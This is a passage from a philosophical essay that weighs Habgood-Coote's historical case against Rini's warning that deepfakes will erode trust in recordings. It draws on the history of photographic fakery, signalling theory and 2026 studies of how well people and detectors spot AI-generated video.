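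His last example is the racial bias of colour film, which involved no deliberate faking. Until the 1980s manufacturers designed colour film and its processing around white skin, and printers checked their colours against reference cards of pale-skinned women. The cards were called "Shirleys" after the first model. Photographs therefore changed the tone of darker skin and often hid dark faces in shadow. Habgood-Coote counts this as a failure in the norms of designing and operating cameras. It fits his view that viewers depend on people they have never heard of, in this case chemists and printers. But bad film stock rarely makes people seem to have done something they did not do, so the example adds little to the case that people have already lived through mass deception.

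### How "fake" became an insult

Habgood-Coote gives as much weight to what followed the faking as to the fakes themselves, and here he relies on Tucher. In the mid-1880s American reporters took the word "fake" from theatre and underworld slang and cheerfully used it for small inventions that made a story livelier. An 1887 trade journal recommended turning the "washed-out blonde" of 23 who had led a professor astray into a charming brunette of 16. An 1894 handbook allowed imagination in "non-essentials" as long as the essentials were true.

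By the late 1890s reporters had come to see themselves as professionals who dealt in facts, and boasting about making things up embarrassed them. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensationalist *New York World* put up signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!" "Fake" became a word for dishonest work, and people soon also applied it to butter and prizefights.

Commercial and artistic photographers adopted the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. They used it for retouching, and some were proud of faking because it took a skill that the owner of a cheap Kodak lacked. Edward Steichen argued in 1903 that "every photograph is a fake from start to finish", because the photographer's choices always affect the print.

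The new news photographers needed to distance themselves from such colleagues, so they presented themselves as daring reporters who went to the scene and photographed what was there, and they made "faker" an insult. Their trade journals exposed a newspaper that had printed a picture of the wrong burning city, and another that had removed a crowd of onlookers from a photograph of the King of England inspecting a machine gun. One woman had accepted ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds so that a photographer could pass her off as a suicide. Tucher points out that the critics chose the most outrageous fakes and mostly ignored the small improvements to snow and sky that everybody made.

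Habgood-Coote concludes that photographers dealt with faking by changing their norms, and Tucher's evidence supports him. But she calls technical improvements "critical too". Smaller cameras, faster shutters and better flashes let photographers catch events they would once have had to stage. Photographers also asked the public to trust them because they let the camera record what was in front of it. One writer claimed in 1900 that the camera tells news stories with "no fiction, no exaggerating of facts". This view is close to the idea of photography that Rini starts from.

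### From past fakes to present fears

Habgood-Coote draws two conclusions from this history. In the blog post, which is about how people behave, he argues that if fakes destroy trust, those of the 1880s and 1890s should have made American readers sceptical of newspaper photographs in general. Instead, they led to a debate among photographers and a stricter norm. The paper is about what people are entitled to believe. Deceptive manipulation was so widespread, he argues, that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video unfit to rely on must say the same about older recordings. Hardly anyone wants to say that, so he concludes that the prediction is overstated.

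There is very little evidence of what readers thought, which is necessary to support the conclusion about behaviour. Tucher studied what photographers and journalists wrote in trade journals and popular magazines, which shows how they argued about faking but not whether the public trusted their pictures. The most relevant remark she quotes is from C. M. Hayes, a former president of the Photographers' Association of America, who said in 1899 that people regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". If he was right, public trust was high while photographers were openly defending fakes, which would support Habgood-Coote's case. But Hayes was praising photography to an audience of photographers. People may also have trusted photographs because they did not know how much retouching went on. In that case the period does not test Rini's prediction, because she expects trust to fall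 once the public knows about the fakes and keeps seeing experts argue over them.

The paper's conclusion has a different weakness. Habgood-Coote describes the history of recordings as a "mixed bag" of reliable and unreliable practices, and one can reject an unreliable practice without doubting every recording ever made. Someone who thinks the *Graphic*'s composographs were worthless as evidence can still trust a family album from 1927. Similarly, someone could predict that deepfakes will make anonymous online video worthless as evidence, which would be a serious loss, and still believe the Zapruder film.

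The history is evidence against the view that the mere possibility of faking is enough to destroy trust. Photographers have been able to make convincing composites since at least the 1850s, and people have gone on learning from photographs. This makes Foer's prediction that faked video will destroy faith in a common reality look much less likely. But nearly all the evidence concerns still photographs. Once film and video existed, people who doubted a photograph could look for footage of the same event, and faked video takes away that option.

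### Exceptionalism, new words and "post-truth"

Habgood-Coote argues against the view that deepfakes are "historically unprecedented". He traces this view partly to the "neosemantic fallacy", a term he credits to Thi Nguyen, which is the mistake of inferring from a new word that there must be a new kind of thing. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, so people assume that the problem does too. He grants that some writers, including Rini, mention older fakes, but complains that they treat these as isolated exceptions.

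The fallacy may well explain why deepfakes seem so new, but it doesn't show that they aren't new, since people also coin words for new things. The older word "fake" can mislead in the opposite way, because counting together everything it has described makes the past look more deceptive than it was. The word once covered both softened wrinkles and invented executions, and Tucher notes that Fineman's exhibition used it for everything from tinted daguerreotypes to surrealist art.

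Habgood-Coote finds better support in earlier alarms about photography. In 1985 *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored picture of a UFO on its cover and announced that digital retouching meant the end of photography "as evidence of anything". The prediction was wrong, which should make people wary of similar ones, although a false alarm about one technology is only weak evidence about the next.

He connects the exceptionalism with what he calls the post-truth narrative. After the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election in 2016, popular books presented political lies, troll factories and, later, deepfakes as symptoms of a recent crisis in democracies that had once respected the truth. Habgood-Coote disputes this history by citing European empires and white supremacist governments, which had institutions for keeping people ignorant. He thinks writers on deepfakes make a similar mistake when they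 imagine that malicious manipulation of recordings is recent. He also thinks that forgetting the older fakes makes the new ones look worse.

This is a fair criticism of Schick, who wrote that until recently media manipulation was done by specialists and powerful institutions. It is a weaker criticism of Rini, whose argument assumes only that there was a period when recordings were good enough to settle disputes.

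### The golden era of documentary photography

Habgood-Coote calls the idea of a golden period in which recordings "unproblematically accurately represented the world" a fiction, but he comes close to granting that there was one. Earlier in the same section, he asks how newspapers got from widespread manipulation to "the golden era of documentary photography in which manipulation was rare and frowned upon", and he says that manipulation became less common after the 1930s. Both can be true, since news photographers may have avoided manipulation while propagandists and advertisers did not. But a defender of Rini can accept the whole history and reply that the backstop was a twentieth-century achievement that deepfakes could now undo.

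Some photographers broke the norm against manipulation even in the golden era. The Intercept's *How Photography Can Destroy Reality* (2015) describes an exhibition in the Bronx of posed and manipulated documentary photographs from the previous 150 years. One of them was Paul Hansen's picture of a funeral in Gaza, which kept its World Press Photo prize after critics accused him of manipulating its tones. Tucher reports that in 2015 the competition disqualified a fifth of its finalists, mostly for excessive processing. These cases also show how much stricter the norm had become since Steichen's time.

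Habgood-Coote could answer that people can rebuild a norm they built once. But building it was slow the first time. The *Graphic* was still printing composographs some twenty years after the better newspapers had disowned faking.

Rini's best examples are also a problem for Habgood-Coote's explanation of the golden era. Abraham Zapruder was an amateur, and Nixon's tapes came from his own recording system, so the professional norms of photojournalism cannot be the main reason people believed either recording. People must have believed them in good part because film and tape were hard to fake convincingly at the time.

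## Whether AI video breaks the comparison with the past

When Rini made her prediction in 2020, she raised faked photographs as an objection to it. Kodak's technicians had found no sign of faking in the Cottingley fairy pictures, although they refused to certify them. Stalin's retouchers removed one comrade after another from a 1926 group photograph until only Stalin was left. The objection was that people had known about such tricks for decades and still trusted testimony, so deepfakes should be no worse. Rini gave four reasons why they would be. Habgood-Coote complains that she treats the older fakes as isolated exceptions, which is not quite fair, since she calls the fairy pictures the start of a century-long trend and none of her reasons requires earlier fakes to have been rare.

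### Rini's four differences

One of the four reasons is psychological. Moving pictures grip people more than stills do, perhaps because they unfold over time and tell a story, so Rini expects a loss of faith in video to affect people more. Habgood-Coote does not answer this, and his examples cannot test it because nearly all of them are stills. This may be the weakest of the four reasons, though. Rini points out that people pay to watch films far more often than to look at photographs, but cinema audiences know that most of what they watch is fiction.

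She also thinks that deepfakes will let people quickly fake footage to answer a challenge. In 2016 Corey Lewandowski, Donald Trump's campaign manager, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that more than 100 reporters and cameras had been there and none had captured it. Journalists then found two videos, shot from different angles, that showed him doing it. The videos settled the matter because nobody believed that anyone could fake two matching ones so fast. The nearest precedent in Habgood-Coote's history is the *Graphic*'s composographs, which were staged pictures of current scandals, but a composograph would not have settled an argument about what a camera had caught.

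Rini's third worry is that AI video can be mass-produced. Authoritarian governments already flood the internet with conflicting stories to make people give up on working out what is true. They do not need anyone to believe a particular story. Habgood-Coote has a partial answer, because American newspapers of the 1880s altered nearly all their pictures, so altered images in large numbers are not new. But the engravers were mostly making pictures livelier, not publishing rival versions of the same event.

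Rini thinks perhaps the most important reason is that video has been a backstop for photographs. In late 2019 a photograph circulated on Twitter in which Joe Biden seemed to be nibbling his wife's finger at a rally. A journalist who suspected the picture was doctored looked for a video, which showed something only slightly less strange. Rini suspects that Photoshop has already reduced photographs to a kind of testimony, and that people have hardly noticed because they could still check photographs against video.

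If she is right, Habgood-Coote loses some of the support he takes from Lopes, who observed that digital photography had brought no catastrophe. People may have kept trusting photographs after Photoshop partly because video could back them up. Habgood-Coote could reply that photographs had no such support when Mumler and Appert were selling their fakes. That is fair, but people then depended on photographs much less for news.

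### Millière on deep learning as a new medium

Raphaël Millière (2022), in *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media*, gives a different reason to think that deepfakes break with the past. He grants that older methods could also make people mistake a composite for a record, and that deep learning only makes this easier. But he considers the way the pictures are made to be new.

Someone who retouches a photograph with ordinary software changes one part and leaves the rest alone, whereas a generative model can edit a photograph by producing an entirely new picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and almost any random choice of those numbers looks like noise, so realistic pictures take up a tiny region of all the possibilities. By training on many examples, the model learns to describe that region with far fewer numbers. Each point in the resulting "latent space" corresponds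 to a picture. To edit a photograph, the program can find the point whose picture resembles it most, move that point in a direction such as "older" or "facing left", and generate the picture at the new position. Millière shows a photograph of Bertrand Russell next to a model's reconstruction, which is a good likeness but lacks his pipe.

A new medium need not create a new social problem. Habgood-Coote's precedents concern what people do with fakes, and how Appert had assembled his pictures made no difference to his customers. Still, two of Millière's observations complicate the comparison. He describes how a user could take a generated picture of a red car seen from the left and smoothly rotate the car until it is seen from the right. A second camera angle made the evidence against Lewandowski so convincing, and a faker with that ability could produce one.

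He also observes that many smartphones already use deep learning to brighten and sharpen pictures, which adds details the sensor never recorded. News photographers' norm is to leave the recorded scene unaltered, which is harder to define when the camera has generated part of it. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes the boundary between deepfakes and other altered media as increasingly blurred, because people combine generated material with ordinary retouching and compression.

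This makes Habgood-Coote's very wide definition of a deepfake seem less odd. However, the definition also requires a recording device, and a model that generates a clip from a typed description uses no camera, unless one counts the cameras that recorded its training examples.

### Whether fakes defeat themselves

Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, argue that recordings can survive a good deal of faking, as animal signals do. They describe four things that keep animal signals honest and look for each of them in photography:

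- Common interest. Nestlings and their parents both want the nestlings fed, so begging is usually honest. People who share family albums or holiday pictures usually want them to be accurate too.
- Physical limits. Funnel-web spiders fighting over a web judge each other's weight by how the web shakes, which a light spider can do little about. A Polaroid is similarly hard to turn into a composite.
- Cost. A signal stays honest if faking it costs more than sending it honestly. Taking a photograph is easier than doctoring one.
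- Punishment. Rhesus monkeys harass a monkey that finds food and fails to call the others, and newspapers punish photographers who manipulate pictures.

They add that trust can make sense even when fakes are common. An insect can afford to visit many flowers without pollen if the visits cost it little, but a few carnivorous flowers may be enough to make it stay away. Their reasoning amounts to a simple condition. If p is the share of videos that are genuine, B is what a viewer gains by believing a genuine one and C is what she loses by believing a fake, then trusting video pays on average when

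p × B > (1 − p) × C

If only one video in four is genuine, trusting video is still worthwhile as long as B is more than three times C. Atencia-Linares and Artiga imagine a world in which most fakes show cats in funny situations, and believing them would do little harm. But viewers can trust cat videos while doubting political ones, for which C may be very large.

The philosophers' argument also depends on fakes being hard to make. In 2022 they could say that a convincing deepfake took a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time and plenty of good footage. They supposed that their case was stronger for video than for photographs, because video was harder to fake. They concede that viewers might stop responding to recordings if fakes ever became as easy to produce as honest pictures. That prospect looked remote in 2022 but is much closer now.

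In *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes*, Crippen shares their view that fakes would stop working if they became too common. He thinks people can make deepfakes less harmful by becoming sceptical of all images again, as they had reason to be before photography. Deepfakes would then return people to an old situation rather than create a new one. Rini could accept nearly all of this, because she warned about a world in which photographs deserve no more trust than drawings.

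Cavedon-Taylor doubts that the harm would fade. Trolling became a normal part of life online, though someone in the early days of the internet might have predicted that it would die out because it relied on other people being sincere or on trolls being few. It also took on nastier forms, such as doxxing (publishing someone's private information) and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false report). Unlike deepfakes, much trolling never relied on deception. But swatting does, and it fits Atencia-Linares and Artiga's own model rather well. Police who know about false reports still have to respond, because ignoring a real emergency would do too much harm. Fake videos of disasters or attacks could keep working for the same reason.

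The comparison with mimicry also leaves out people who benefit when trust collapses. A harmless snake gains nothing from its stripes once predators ignore them, but a government that floods the internet with rubbish, or a politician who wants to dismiss a genuine recording, gains a great deal when viewers stop believing video. Others do not care whether viewers believe a fake. In January 2018 a Reddit user asked for a fake gay video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya, and explained, "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

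### How convincing AI video has become

In 2023 Habgood-Coote called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and gave examples. A video from the 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed Volodymyr Zelensky's head off-centre on a neck of a different colour. In another, Vladimir Putin's teeth popped in and out of view. A fake Elon Musk advertised a cryptocurrency scam in a voice that sounded like text-to-speech software. Habgood-Coote accepted that perfect fakes might arrive soon, but he took the existing ones as evidence of how hard perfect fakes were to make.

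Fake voices were already better than that. Millière mentions a 2021 documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain that used a clone of his voice to read one of his emails. Critics did not notice the fake until the director admitted it. In 2019, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone so well that an employee who knew him transferred $243,000.

AI video has since improved a great deal and now takes much less skill to make. Programs such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo produce it from a short written description or a single image. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 people watching 40 real and 40 generated videos without faces. Their gaze followed the same patterns in both.

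People are only a little better than chance at telling AI video from real video. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 made by three generators, including Google's Veo 3. They were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with historical and film scenes than with nature, and they often judged the nature clips to be AI-generated.

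*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) used videos of crises, which matter more to Rini's argument than landscapes do. Twenty reviewers labelled each video "real", "uncertain" or "generated". They recognised 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed-source ones. For Seedance 2.0, a closed-source generator, the figure was 40.7%. A fake of a well-known politician may still be harder to make convincing, since viewers know the face and voice, but Habgood-Coote's description of the typical deepfake is out of date.

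The same study also supports his doubts about detection software. One group of detectors, AI models that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, caught 70.5% of videos generated from text alone, 42.7% of those generated from a given first frame, and 28.3% of those generated from both a first and a last frame. Someone who starts with real pictures of a real place can therefore make a fake that such software will probably miss.

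### Doubts about genuine video

Rini worries mainly that people will reject genuine recordings. In the crisis study, reviewers called real videos "generated" in 22.8% of their judgments and were uncertain in another 5.3%.

The effect of such errors depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 crisis videos are fake and viewers make mistakes at the same rates as the reviewers, who recognised 60.3% of the fakes overall. They would reject about 60 fakes and about 205 genuine videos, so more than three quarters of the videos they rejected would be real. Many viewers would therefore be ready to agree with someone who sought the liar's dividend by calling a genuine video fake.

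This probably overstates the suspicion of ordinary viewers. The reviewers had to consider whether each video was made by a machine, while people scrolling through the news usually don't think about that. Viewers who know that fakes are rare may also be more hesitant to call something fake.

The figure also cannot show where the suspicion comes from. Rini would attribute it to experience with fakes, while Habgood-Coote, who told Marketplace that alarm about deepfakes could be self-fulfilling, would attribute more of it to warnings. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing fakes to one group, giving alarming articles to a second and leaving a third alone, then asking all three to judge the same genuine videos. If those who read the articles became more suspicious than those who saw the fakes, that would be evidence for Habgood-Coote's claim, and he offered none in the interview.

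Ordinary experience could well produce doubt even if nobody warned of an epistemic apocalypse. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, the writer had expected to be fooled, if at all, by something momentous, such as a world leader's fake speech, but the first political fakes to succeed were banal. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that doubt may build up through small embarrassments rather than the great public crises Rini imagined.

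### The elections that deepfakes did not disrupt

Rini wrote that she was looking "perhaps five years or ten" ahead, which means 2025 to 2030. At the start of that period, Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argued in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that the political damage Rini and others had predicted had not appeared. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's campaign published fake pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the health official whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis left the race half a year later, and Trump won the presidency. Cavedon-Taylor also cites an analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries during 2023, which found little effect on election results.

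Habgood-Coote does not accept that the technology merely needs more time to have the predicted effect. Cloned voices were already good enough to deceive, and a video can spread widely if it fools people who glance at it on a small screen. He thinks politics in many democracies is already so full of spin, lies and bullshit that deepfakes make little difference.

This is good evidence against predictions that deepfakes would swing elections, but weaker evidence against Rini. She predicted a slow loss of trust in recordings, which could happen without changing any election result. Cavedon-Taylor's cases also predate the generators in the 2026 studies. His explanation may be a stronger objection to her argument than his evidence is. If politicians were lying this freely while people still trusted recordings, the fear of being exposed by one was doing little to keep them honest.

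He takes no comfort from this. If deepfakes are harmless only because politics is already so dishonest, making politics more truthful would let them do more harm. He calls this a catch-22 and counts it as one reason against such reforms, though not necessarily a decisive one. The argument is awkward for Habgood-Coote, who wants to repair the institutions people rely on for knowledge. But it seems to underrate those repairs, since a public with better sources would also have better ways to check a suspicious video.

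### Whether norms have followed

Habgood-Coote hoped that people would come to condemn deepfakes as photojournalists had condemned faked photographs. Some political organisations have shown little sign of embarrassment about using them. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party posted a fake video in which Trump urged Belgium to leave environmental treaties, and later said that it had only wanted to start a conversation. In 2020 Extinction Rebellion activists made a fake video in which the Belgian prime minister linked COVID-19 to deforestation. These cases, like the DeSantis campaign, show that anonymity is not the only obstacle to a norm against deepfakes. Photojournalists turned against faking because they needed the public to believe their pictures, but campaigners who want to provoke people or ridicule a rival may not need to be believed.

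Platforms made rules about deepfakes early. Reddit banned its deepfake forum in February 2018 for breaking its policy on involuntary pornography. Facebook announced a ban on deepfakes in early 2020 but exempted parody and satire, and Rini expected deceivers to exploit the exemption. The philosopher Alex Barber, whose work Cavedon-Taylor summarises, would protect some satirical deepfakes even if they carry no label, which conflicts with any rule that every deepfake must be labelled.

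The norm against sexual deepfakes is enforced more strongly. According to Cavedon-Taylor's survey, more and more jurisdictions were outlawing pornographic deepfakes made without consent by 2024. He also describes how a British woman known as Jodie found deepfakes of herself online and discovered that a close friend from university was responsible. The friend admitted it and received a suspended prison sentence. Anonymous offenders are harder to punish. The pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread across social media in early 2024 came from 4chan, where users post anonymously.

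Other proposals would help viewers recognise genuine recordings instead of catching fakes. Oliver Laas suggests keeping a tamper-proof record of who has had access to a recording and whether anyone has interfered with it. This fits Habgood-Coote's view that viewers depend on everyone who handles a recording, because viewers could check some of those people's work. But Laas wants to build the record on a blockchain, which Habgood-Coote cites as an example of technochauvinism.
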